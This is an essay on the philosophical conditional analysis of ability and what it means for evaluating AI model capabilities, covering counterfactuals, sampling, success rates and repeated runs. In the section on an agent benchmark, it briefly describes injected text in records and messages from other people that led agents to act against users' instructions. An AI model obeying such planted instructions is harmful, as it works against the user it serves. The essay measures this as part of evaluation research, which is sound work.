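# The Conditional Analysis of Ability and What AI Models Can Do

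## The conditional analysis and why it is applied to AI models

The conditional analysis is a philosophical theory of ability, according to which a subject S can do an act X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X. On this view, a woman sitting in a chair can stand up because she would stand up if she tried, while a man with his leg in plaster from hip to ankle cannot bend his knee because he would fail if he tried. Philosophers have argued about the analysis and its forerunners since the eighteenth century, mostly in disputes about free will. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapted it to artificial intelligence. Developers, regulators and users want to know what AI models can do, such as whether a model can pass a bar exam or help design a toxic molecule, but hardly anyone had asked what it means to have a capability.

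The clause "would do X if S tried" is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it is. The seated woman may have no thought of getting up, but her ability to do so depends on what would happen if she tried. Some authors use "chose", "decided" or "intended" instead of "tried". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "tried" and adds that the main objections don't depend on the choice. The theory is appealing largely because its right-hand side doesn't contain "can" or "able", so it explains ability in terms of trying and doing, which one might hope to understand first.

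The "if and only if" in the analysis joins two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The sufficiency claim is that if S would do X on trying, then S can do X. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples in which someone would succeed on trying but cannot do X because they are unable to try. The necessity claim is that if S can do X, then S would do X on trying. The standard counterexample is J. L. Austin's golfer, who misses a short putt that he is able to hole. An evaluator who sees a model try to break into a computer system and succeed relies on the sufficiency claim when she reports that it can. If the model tries and fails, she relies on the necessity claim when she reports that it cannot, and a decision that the model is safe to release may rest on that report.

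### Hume, Moore and the everyday cases

The idea predates the name "conditional analysis". In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines, so that someone who chooses to stay still or to move may do so. He called this "hypothetical liberty" and thought that everyone had it except prisoners in chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* notes that this single kind of liberty replaced the two he had distinguished in his earlier *Treatise*. Hume wanted to end the dispute over liberty and necessity. If liberty is only a matter of what follows from our choices, it is compatible with every action having a cause, and the dispute had been about words. One can accept the conditional as an account of ability and still think that Hume was wrong about freedom.

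G. E. Moore, in *Ethics* (1912), came closer to ordinary talk about what people can do. He was examining a moral theory that ranks an action against the others the agent could have done, so he needed to explain what "could have done" means. He called an action voluntary if the agent would not have done it had they chosen, just beforehand, not to do it. Later in the book he gave examples of abilities that go unused. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, though he did not, but he could not have run two miles in five. Cats can climb trees and dogs cannot, even when no cat is climbing one. He tentatively suggested that "I could" is often short for "I should, if I had chosen", with "should" in its older sense of "would". He ended the chapter unsure whether free will requires some further sense of "could" that nobody had yet stated.

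One of Moore's examples, the one closest to AI, fits the conditional analysis badly. Some steamships can make 20 knots and others cannot exceed 15, but no ship makes 20 knots because it chose to. Moore thought people might mean that the ship would make 20 knots if the men on board chose, so that the ship has the ability but the crew makes the choice. Saying that a language model can translate Finnish because it would do so if a user asked similarly attributes the ability to the model and the choice to the user. Moore did not need to consider whether this account works for a system that may refuse a request.

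The analysis gives the right answer in most everyday cases. If Moore had chosen to walk his mile, he would have walked it, and if he had tried to run two miles in five minutes, he would have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a typical person satisfies the conditional for many acts and fails to satisfy it for many others, and this division roughly matches what she can and cannot do. Even those who reject the analysis therefore need to explain why it comes so close. Part of the explanation is surely that people find out what they can do by trying. Someone who wonders whether she can still do a handstand attempts one. Normally nothing prevents her from trying, so whether she succeeds depends on her strength, her balance and the floor, which are what she wanted to know about.

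### Ability, possibility and disposition

Ability is narrower than possibility. Leaving some disputed cases aside, if a person can do something, it is possible that she does it, but many things are possible that nobody is able to do. A burglar who knows nothing about a safe might dial its combination on the first try. Yet if he is asked beforehand whether he can open it, he should say no. The conditional analysis gives the same answer, because he would almost certainly fail if he tried. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses the term "simple ability" for a weaker sense in which the lucky burglar was able to open the safe, and in which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one. People who ask what somebody can do generally also want to know whether the result is under the person's control, and the conditional analysis is an attempt to express control by tying the result to the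 trying.

Ability also differs from disposition, a property of behaving in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. A glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it, and a sleeping swimmer still has the ability to swim, which has led some philosophers to hold that abilities are a special kind of disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass is not an agent, so it has only dispositions. Understanding French is a power that agents have, but understanding is not normally an action, so by this definition it is not an ability, whereas speaking French is.

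If only agents have abilities, nobody can attribute abilities to AI models without first showing that they are agents. Harding and Sharadin avoid this dispute by noting that people use the same words for the abilities of humans and of things that are plainly not agents. Ordinary speakers say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and biologists say that certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins. Philosophical work on human abilities should therefore help us understand models to some extent, whether or not models are agents. Philosophers mostly say "ability" and evaluators "capability", but the two words can be used for the same thing.

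*Capabilities* (2024) uses "capability" differently. It counts any disposition as a capability if somebody has an interest in its being realised, so a brain tumour has capabilities in the eyes of the patient's enemies. On that usage, a model could gain a capability without changing, merely because someone began to care what it does. An evaluator who reports that a model can write malware is describing the model, so the conditional analysis suits her purpose better.

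Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because she is in a position to do it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. The conditional analysis reads most naturally as an account of specific ability, whereas claims about what an AI model can do are mostly about general ability.

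### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its core is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. The scores depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one use to the next.

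A further step turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73 per cent. At 0.5 the figure rises to about 88 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 62. As the temperature approaches zero the higher-scoring token becomes all but certain. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and passes the longer sequence back to the function to get the next one. Every draw affects the draws that follow, so the same prompt can lead the same model to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

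Training usually has two phases. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues the text it receives, so it may respond to an exam question with another exam question. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, for instance on examples of requests with suitable replies, which makes it likely to answer requests fittingly. This phase commonly also makes the model likely to refuse requests that the developers consider harmful, so a refusal depends on the weights as much as a correct answer does.

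Random sampling makes it possible for a model to succeed at a task it lacks the ability to do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program named UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and draws every token with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, yet it can do very little. Real models also give some probability, however tiny, to nearly every text, so a capability must require more than the possibility of success.

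Applying the analysis to a model also requires deciding what S is, because the line between a model and its circumstances is less obvious than it is for a person. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. They treat the sampling procedure, and any filters or hidden instructions a developer adds, as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention. Its principle is that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test may count as part of the model, and whatever they vary counts as circumstance.

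Prompts are part of the circumstances because they can vary while the query stays the same. A query is one instance of a task, such as adding 23 and 34. The prompt can be worded as "What is 23 + 34?" or as a request for the sum of 23 and 34, and a model may do well with one wording and badly with another.

### Scores, competence and trying

Evaluators commonly measure capabilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of queries with a rule for marking the outputs, and its score summarises the marks, often as the share of correct answers. A model that solves 870 of 1,000 arithmetic problems scores 87 per cent. That score reflects how the model performed with particular prompts and settings. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes such a score as a noisy aggregate and warns against attributing a single failed item to a lack of capability, since the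 cause may be an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that extracts the answer.

Inferring an ability from a test score requires further argument, which is often missing. Researchers describe language models in terms of human capabilities, testing them for reasoning, theory of mind and even morality. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), they have largely ignored the standards that designers of human tests use to make sure a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) advises against simply giving human tests to language models, because it remains unclear whether anything in a model is comparable to human cognition.

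Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how much of that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with an imaginary man called Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will get some vases wrong in a poorly lit room or when he is distracted, but he still has the ability. They see the same pattern in models. Adding a few worked examples to a prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, improves results on many tasks without changing the model's weights.

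*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the case of a child who fails a false-belief test only because she misunderstands the question. The test checks whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A base model that cannot reply in the format of such a test may similarly show the competence in the probabilities it gives to the alternative answers. These cases are persuasive, but the distinction is easy to abuse, since anyone determined to defend a model can blame every failure on the test conditions. Kevin's case is clear because the story stipulates his competence and everybody knows that bad light impairs eyesight, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that could keep a language model from showing its competence.

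The conditional analysis suggests switching the lights on, having Kevin try, and seeing how he does. This works because Kevin will try. Evaluators of people usually assume that participants will try, and when they doubt it, they can give instructions and practice trials and include attention checks, which are questions that expose participants who aren't reading. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that comparisons between people and models are often uneven because the models get the question "zero-shot", with no examples. Even an evaluator who corrected this would have only an instruction and an output from which to judge whether the model tried.

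Suppose a model is told to persuade someone to buy something and does it badly. The model may lack the ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes another possible cause, a propensity, meaning a systematic tendency in behaviour. A system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. One might say that a salesman like this could have made the sale but did not really try. To say the same of the model, one has to know what would count as the model trying. Receiving the instruction is a poor candidate, because the instruction comes from the evaluator, and people often receive instructions without trying to follow them. The output is not obviously a better candidate. A wrong sum may be a failed attempt at adding or a plausible-looking continuation produced without any adding, and a refusal looks like no attempt at all.

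Evaluators also cannot rely on assumptions about what the model wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goals in most situations, whereas researchers still dispute which drives, if any, to attribute to language models. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by counting only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task, without insisting that this is really trying. Nobody has shown which part of the process from instruction to output is the trying, so "if S tried" has no settled meaning when S is a language model.

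## Austin's missed putt and failure on a single trial

In one of the best-known cases against the conditional analysis, S actually tries. The analysis should be easiest to apply in such cases, because nobody has to imagine what would have happened. In *Ifs and Cans*, a lecture to the British Academy, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. The analysis implies that he could not have holed it, since he tried and missed.

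Much of the lecture deals with Moore's suggestion that "I could" is often short for "I should, if I had chosen". Austin pointed out that "if" does not always introduce a condition. From "I panted if I ran" we may infer that if the speaker did not pant, he did not run. But we don't infer from "I can if I choose" that if the speaker cannot, he does not choose to. We infer that he can, whatever he chooses. Austin compared "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not you want them. This argument concerns one English phrase, however, and a philosopher could accept it and still hold that plain "I can" means "I shall succeed if I try". Austin granted that proposal some plausibility, and argued against it in a footnote with the example of the putt.

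### The argument from the putt

Later writers usually replace Austin with an unnamed good golfer. She tried to hole the putt and missed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, but she could have. Someone can therefore have an ability without satisfying the conditional, so the necessity claim is false.

Inferring from the miss that the conditional is false relies on the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The theory ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true when q holds in the closest worlds where p holds. Most philosophers also assume that no other world is as close to the actual world as it is to itself (centering), so when p is actually true, we need only check whether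 q is too. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, gives the example of a dog owner who says "If I had a dog, I would go for a walk every day". She does have a dog, so the truth of the conditional depends on whether she actually walks every day. Likewise, the golfer did try, so we need only check whether the ball went in.

Robert Nozick rejected centering. He thought the closest worlds include a few besides the actual one, and the golfer may well hole her putt in those. Jaster points out that this does not save the analysis. The actual world is still among the closest, and she misses in it, so it is still false that she would have holed the putt.

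The more disputable step is the claim that she could have holed the putt. Austin insisted that he was talking about "conditions as they precisely were", not about a calmer day or a smoother green. He also thought that "further experiments" might confirm that he could have done it that time although he did not. If the golfer puts the ball back on the same spot and holes it nineteen times in twenty, she has good reason to be annoyed about the miss.

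Austin foresaw the objection that if a golfer tried her hardest and missed, something must have caused the miss, and whatever caused it made her unable to succeed. He replied that this argument depends on a modern belief that everything has an explanation, which is foreign to the ordinary word "can". In ordinary thinking, a human ability sometimes fails to produce success, and for no reason. A remark about the history of a word will not do much to persuade a convinced determinist, but she doesn't have to accept that part of his reply. She can say that a slight tremor caused the miss and still deny that it took away the golfer's ability. Jaster takes roughly this view, treating every failure by an able agent as interference, like a swimmer's cramp. She reaches the same verdict as Austin on the conditional analysis.

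Evaluators routinely repeat trials of language models under the same conditions. They can keep the weights, the prompt and the temperature fixed, so that two runs differ only in which tokens the program randomly draws. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 as an AI agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. They asked it to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers through a simulated payment app. They arranged for the first payment, to a coworker called Alex, to go through but return an error message that left it unclear whether it had. In one run the model looked at its past payments, found the $200, and paid the other seven people. In another run of the same task it started again without checking and paid Alex twice. The successful run is a good reason to think the model could have avoided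 the double payment in the other run, and it is the sort of further experiment that Austin had in mind.

### The reply from specific ability

Defenders of the analysis can answer that it concerns only specific ability, which is being in a position to do something then and there. The golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt, as the conditional implies, but she kept her general ability to hole putts like it. When she says "I could have holed it", she is right about the general ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke's *Ifs and Cans Revisited* (1962), a response to Austin's lecture, suggests an approach very much like this one.

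According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, Austin himself separated general abilities from opportunities and from particular exercises of an ability throughout his work, including this lecture. His claim was about that putt on that occasion, so the defender has to say that Austin was mistaken about what he meant.

The reply also makes the notion of specific ability uninformative. Suppose that the tennis player at the service line, who has the specific ability to serve, hits the ball into the net. By the defender's account she lacked the specific ability after all, although nothing she needed was missing. Anyone who tries anything would have the specific ability if they succeed and lack it if they fail, so saying that someone had it would add nothing to the record of what happened. The putt is then no counterexample to the analysis, but the analysis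 no longer helps an evaluator who already knows that a run failed and wants to know what the model can do in general.

### The lucky bull

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described the reverse of Austin's case, a success without the ability. A hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life but cannot do it again, because he lacks the ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny used this case and another about drawing cards from a pack to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility, because whatever happens is possible, but people can do something once without being able to do it.

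The darts player is as much a problem for the conditional analysis as for the theories Kenny was attacking. He tried to hit the bull and he hit it. Given centering, the actual world is the only one to check, so the conditional is true, and the analysis implies that he has the ability even though the throw was lucky. This counts against the sufficiency claim, and it doesn't require an example of someone who is unable to try.

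Nozick's view does help here. If the conditional must also hold in a few nearby worlds, the darts player fails the test, because in most of them his dart lands somewhere else. So giving up centering handles the lucky hit but not the unlucky miss. A defender who prefers to keep centering can say that the player had a specific ability for the length of one throw. That is consistent, but it means he gained and lost an ability within seconds while his arm, eyes and skill stayed the same.

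Austin was wary of counting a performance as proof of ability. He remarked in another footnote that there are good reasons for not saying that someone who lifts his finger has directly verified "I can lift my finger", though he did not spell them out. He was discussing P. H. Nowell-Smith, who had asked how we could establish that a man could have read Jane Austen's *Emma* last night when he actually read *Persuasion*. Nowell-Smith answered that the man must have managed similar tasks often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing must have prevented him on the night, which means, for instance, that there was a copy in the house. Austin rejected the conditional theory that Nowell-Smith built on this, but accepted the description of the evidence for the sake of argument. That description seems right whether or not the theory is, because we find out what people can do by watching them do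 it repeatedly.

### One run or several

Evaluators often run a model only once on each task because runs cost money. Under the conditional analysis with centering, every pass then implies that the model can do the task, and every failure implies that it cannot. The analysis therefore treats a chance failure, like Austin's missed putt, as inability and a lucky pass, like a fluke bullseye in darts, as ability.

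These errors tend to cancel out in the average score, which is one reason to be content with a single run, but the average hides how consistent a model is. Imagine two models that both average 60 per cent on a test of ten tasks. The consistent model solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, while the erratic model solves each task with probability 0.6. On a single run, the consistent model always scores six. The erratic model scores exactly six only about a quarter of the time, but it often scores close to six, so one run can't reliably tell the two apart.

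Four runs make the difference plain. Suppose that a model has success rate *p* on a task and that its runs are independent of one another. The probability that it fails all of *k* runs is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and the probability that it succeeds every time is $p^k$. With *p* at 0.6 and four runs, the erratic model solves any given task at least once with probability 0.974 and every time with probability 0.13. For the consistent model the corresponding shares of the test are both 60 per cent. A single run gives verdicts on individual tasks that are worth very little for the erratic model, because a second run would reverse nearly five of the ten on average.

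The same formula shows how little a string of failures can establish. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 128 runs. Its success rate may be zero, but a common convention rules out only those rates that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving $(1-p)^{128} = 0.05$ gives a *p* of about 0.023, so the result is still compatible with a success rate of about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, another hundred runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

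### Floors and ceilings

Lia and Dipta used repeated runs to ask what happens to agents when their surroundings become less cooperative. They started from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps with a program that checks whether the agent has left the apps in the right state, and selected 618 tasks. From each task they made several versions. One was the original, with no added trouble. Others added one of four hazards:

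- a message from some other person who wants to change what the user asked for;
- text planted in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated;
- a request that would require changes in an app the user's task does not involve;
- an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

A final version combined all the hazards that suited the task. The user's instruction and the correct result were the same in every version, so any difference in outcomes came from the surroundings or from chance.

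They reported on sixteen models. Thirteen ran four times on every version, but three ran only once because of the cost of computing. Those three included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models in the study, so we cannot tell whether their successes were reliable or lucky. Averaged over all sixteen models, the pass rate fell from 69.5 per cent on the original tasks to 31.3 per cent with the hazards combined.

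A fall like that can happen in different ways, which Lia and Dipta distinguish using two further numbers. The floor is the share of tasks that a model solves on all four runs, and the ceiling is the share that it solves on at least one. They count a task as lost capability if the model no longer solves it on any run, and as lost reliability if the model solves it on some runs but not all. In their invented example, a model that always solved nine tasks out of ten drops to a 60 per cent pass rate. If it now always solves six tasks and never solves the rest, its floor and ceiling are both 60 per cent, and it has lost only capability. If it can still solve nine tasks but none of them on all four runs, its floor is 0 and its ceiling is 90 per cent, and it has lost reliability.

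The real models lost both, in proportions that depended on their strength. The table shows the strongest and weakest of the thirteen on the original tasks. The floors are approximate because they are the ceilings minus the reported gaps.

| Model and version of the tasks | Pass rate (%) | Floor (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original | 92.5 | 87 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all hazards | 29.5 | 17 | 44.0 |
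| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, original | 33.1 | 8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, all hazards | 14.2 | 1–2 | 32.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the consistent model on the original tasks, with a gap of only 9 points between floor and ceiling. With the hazards, the gap grows to 27 points, and it also widens for the other four of the five strongest models. It narrows for the eight weaker models, but only because their floors were already so low that they had little room to fall. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B-A10B lies between the two imaginary models. Over four runs, it solved 65 per cent of the original tasks at least once. That figure would have been about 80 per cent if it had the same 33 per cent chance on every task, and 33 per cent if it were perfectly consistent.

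All thirteen models lost more capability than reliability. Twelve of them were less likely to succeed at least once in four tries at a task with the hazards combined than in one try at the original. The exception was a smaller Qwen model.

Four runs are few for telling lost capability from lost reliability. A model with a 30 per cent success rate on a task will fail all four about a quarter of the time, and Lia and Dipta would then count the task as lost capability. By the same 5 per cent convention as before, four failures out of four are compatible with a success rate as high as 53 per cent. Some of what is counted as lost capability must therefore be lost reliability. Consistent with this, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once with the hazards combined rose from 29.5 per cent with one run to 37.0 with two, 41.2 with three and 44.0 with four, and it would presumably have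 risen a little more with a fifth. But the rises were getting smaller and the ceiling had dropped by 52 points, so it is hard to believe that more runs would have made up the difference.

A more serious doubt concerns the word "capability". The weights were the same in every version of a task. If the model is its weights and architecture, as Harding and Sharadin propose, then the model did not change between the original task and the one with hazards, and it lost at most the specific ability to do the task in those surroundings. For some failures even this is doubtful. The most harmful hazard was the message from another person. When such a message reached the agent in the combined version, the agent acted on it in 46 per cent of runs on average. In one task the user has chosen a new password and a friend writes to suggest a different one. An agent that sets the friend's password has failed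 the task, but it has hardly shown that it cannot set the user's, just as a golfer who putts towards the wrong hole because a spectator asked her to has hardly shown that she cannot putt towards the right one.

### Which number "can" should follow

Success in at least one of *k* runs does not work as a definition of what a model can do, because whenever the success rate *p* is above zero, the probability of at least one success approaches 1 as *k* grows. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it is 63 per cent for a hundred runs and over 99 per cent for five hundred. Given enough attempts, Kenny's darts player would count as able to hit the bull, and UNIFORM, the program that draws every token at random, would count as able to prove hard theorems. Evaluators who worry about misuse still have reason to favour this standard, since someone who wants a working cyberattack may need only one success.

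Requiring success in all *k* runs is, by contrast, too strict. A golfer who holes 99 short putts in every hundred has a 37 per cent chance of holing a hundred in a row, and her chances of an unbroken run fall with each further putt. She should not lose the ability to hole short putts because she attempts more of them. Under either standard, whether a model can do something would depend partly on *k*, which the evaluator chooses and which has nothing to do with the model.

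The success rate does not depend on *k*, though more runs make the estimate more accurate. It has to be the rate for each task, because the consistent model and the erratic one have the same average across the test. The consistent model's rates are 0 and 1, and everyone will agree that it can do six of the tasks and cannot do the other four. The erratic model succeeds at a rate of 0.6 on every task. It seems wrong to say of any of the ten that it cannot do it, and a little misleading to say without qualification that it can. Jaster accepts this sort of consequence. She replaces the single conditional with the proportion of relevant situations in which an agent succeeds when she intends to, and allows abilities to come in degrees.

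We still need a threshold to decide from a success rate whether a model "can" do a task, and no single threshold suits every purpose. A 60 per cent success rate is very poor for an agent that handles payments, but it may be excellent for a model that writes mathematical proofs if a program can check each proof and discard the bad ones. Even 2.3 per cent may be enough to worry about when the task is dangerous, runs are cheap and the user can recognise a success. The success rate with a given prompt and settings is the same for the payments firm, the mathematician and the attacker, so the capability does not depend on who is interested in it. They differ only in how high the rate must be before they will rely on it.

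## What "would succeed" means when the outcome is left to chance

A success rate describes many runs, whereas the conditional analysis concerns what would happen if the model tried. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.97 on some task, with a given prompt and settings, and nobody ever runs it on that task. Suppose too that every run would count as trying, so that the puzzle about chance is kept apart from the puzzle about trying. Austin's golfer made an attempt, and its result settled the conditional, but here there is no attempt. Is it true that the model would succeed if it tried?

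In the version of the closest-worlds theory that Lewis published in 1973, "it would succeed" is false when the outcome is left to chance. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, and "it would succeed" is true only if the model succeeds in all of them. Worlds where the random draws go well are no closer to the actual world than worlds where they go badly, so the model succeeds in some of the closest worlds and fails in others. "It would fail" is therefore false too. In Lewis's view, the model might succeed and might fail. He treated "would" and "might" as a pair, so that "it would succeed" is true exactly when "it might fail" is false.

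Stalnaker's version always selects a single closest world. The model either succeeds or fails in that world, so exactly one of "it would succeed" and "it would fail" holds. But the facts may not settle which world to select, and then it is indeterminate which of the two holds. Stalnaker (1984) illustrated this with two stories, which Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. One is sure it landed heads and the other is sure it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker saw little inclination to say that one of them must be right this time. A model that nobody ran is like the second coin, so it may be indeterminate whether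 it would have succeeded.

Combined with the conditional analysis, Lewis's theory implies that the model cannot do a task at which it would have a 97 per cent chance of success. Stalnaker's implies that it is indeterminate whether it can. Each theory gives the same verdict on a model with a success rate of 0.03 as on one with 0.97, so neither version of the analysis distinguishes a good model from a bad one. Both would imply that a model with a success rate of exactly 1 can do the task, but sampling nearly always leaves some chance of a wrong answer.

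The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records some disagreement over whether ability involves a "would" or a "might" conditional. For sampled models, "might" is far too weak, because it would count a model as able to do any task it *might* succeed at if it tried, and even UNIFORM might prove a hard theorem.

### Why a high chance does not help

Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome, such as the 0.97 in our example, is not enough to make it true that the outcome *would* happen. Suppose it were enough, and imagine running the model 120 times. Each run would have a 97 per cent chance of success, so the first run would succeed, the second would succeed, and so on to the last. In the logics of both Lewis and Stalnaker, if each of several things would happen on a given supposition, then all of them would happen on it, so all 120 runs would succeed. But the chance of at least one failure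 in 120 runs is $1-0.97^{120}$, or about 97.4 per cent, so at least one run would fail, which is a contradiction. With a higher threshold, such as 0.999999, the same contradiction follows from a larger number of runs.

Hájek rejects the principle that a high chance is enough for "would", and concludes that any chance of failure, however small, makes "it would succeed" false. He applies this far beyond coins and lotteries. According to quantum mechanics, someone who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down, so on his view it is false that if she jumped she would come down. He thinks most counterfactuals that people utter are false for such reasons, though still perfectly good to assert. An evaluator may therefore be right to write "the model would pass this exam" in a report, but that doesn't save the conditional analysis, which ties the truth of "can" to the truth of "would".

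Lewis tried to limit this problem by suggesting that a remarkable coincidence, which he called a quasi-miracle, makes a world further from ours. If so, UNIFORM would fail to prove the theorem, since a proof produced by random typing would be a quasi-miracle. Hájek objects that "remarkable" depends on what people find surprising, and that on Lewis's view nothing remarkable would happen however many times anyone repeated the experiment. Even if Lewis is right, his suggestion doesn't help with the model that has a success rate of 0.97, because its failures are ordinary mistakes that occur in about three of every hundred runs.

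### Hidden facts and degrees of belief

Some philosophers avoid Hájek's conclusion by supposing that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) postulates primitive modal facts, which are facts about what would happen that do not consist in anything more basic. Hájek attributes versions of this view to several others in *Contra counterfactism*, and rejects it. On such a view, our model either has the ability or lacks it, and nobody can observe which. Two models with the same weights, prompt and settings could then differ in ability only because different primitive facts hold of them, which is hard to believe of a capability.

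Others say we should believe "it would succeed" to degree 0.97. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, discusses two accounts that start from probabilities in this way, by Dorothy Edgington and Hannes Leitgeb. This advice is sensible for a single future run, because anyone who has to bet on the run should bet as if the chance of success were 97 per cent.

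This account of ability doesn't distinguish a model that sometimes fails from one we are merely unsure about. Suppose we know that one model succeeds on 97 per cent of its runs. Another model either always succeeds or always fails, and we are 97 per cent sure that it always succeeds. We should be 97 per cent confident that each model would succeed on a single run. But one run would remove our doubt about the second model, while the first would still fail on about 3 per cent of its runs even though we have nothing left to find out about it.

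### "Would probably succeed"

The obvious repair is to put the chance inside the conditional, so that a model can do a task if and only if it would have a high chance of success were it to try. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities this way in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They write that a model with high mathematical capability would answer difficult questions correctly "with some high probability" that depends on measurable properties of the question.

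Now the unrun model has the ability. Lewis's theory gives the same result, because the model has a 97 per cent chance in all the closest worlds where it tries, including those where it goes on to fail. The repair also handles Austin's putt and the lucky bull. Suppose someone runs the model and it fails. We can then have no confidence that it succeeded, but its chance of success was still 0.97 just before the program drew the first token, so "its chance of success would be high if it tried" remains true. Likewise, the hopeless darts player had only a tiny chance before the throw that hit the bull, so he still lacks the ability.

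The price is that abilities no longer add up. Imagine a task of 20 steps, all of which must go right, and a model that gets each step right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The probability that it completes the task is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

If "high" means at least 0.9, the model can do each step but not the whole task. Under that standard it can do three steps in a row (0.91) but not four (0.89). To complete all 20 steps with probability 0.97, it would need to get each step right about 99.85 per cent of the time.

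We should accept this consequence. A typist who can type any given word without a mistake may still be unable to type a whole novel without one. The original analysis, with its plain "would", rules this out, because if she would get each word right on trying to type the novel, she would get them all right. Voudouris and colleagues recommend measuring how the probability of success changes with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps. Here that means reporting the whole curve $0.97^n$ instead of a verdict for one length.

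The curve assumes that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. If the same runs that fail at one step also fail at all the others, the model completes the task with probability 0.97. If no run contains more than one failure, the probability is 0.40. If an agent always notices a failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, each step succeeds with probability 0.9991 and the whole task with about 0.98. An evaluator who tests the steps of a dangerous task separately therefore can't infer from the results how well the model would do at the whole task, with or without a person checking its work.

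### Holding the noise fixed

So far chance has meant something like the toss of a truly unpredictable coin. But a language model's random draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that calculates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the weights, prompt, sampling settings, generator state and details of the arithmetic also fixes the output. "If someone ran the model with seed 7 on this machine, it would succeed" can therefore be plainly true.

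This fits Mellor's (2018) reply to Hájek in *Chances and Conditionals*. Mellor argues that chances don't make counterfactuals false, because a chance is compatible with hidden variables that determine the outcome. A seed is such a hidden variable, but "if the model tried, it would succeed" does not mention a seed. Hájek argues that most counterfactuals would be false even in a deterministic world, because "if I jumped" covers many slightly different jumps, a few of which end badly. "If the model tried" likewise covers many seeds, and about 3 per cent of them lead to failure. For a model that nobody has run, the earlier problem comes back with seeds in place of chances.

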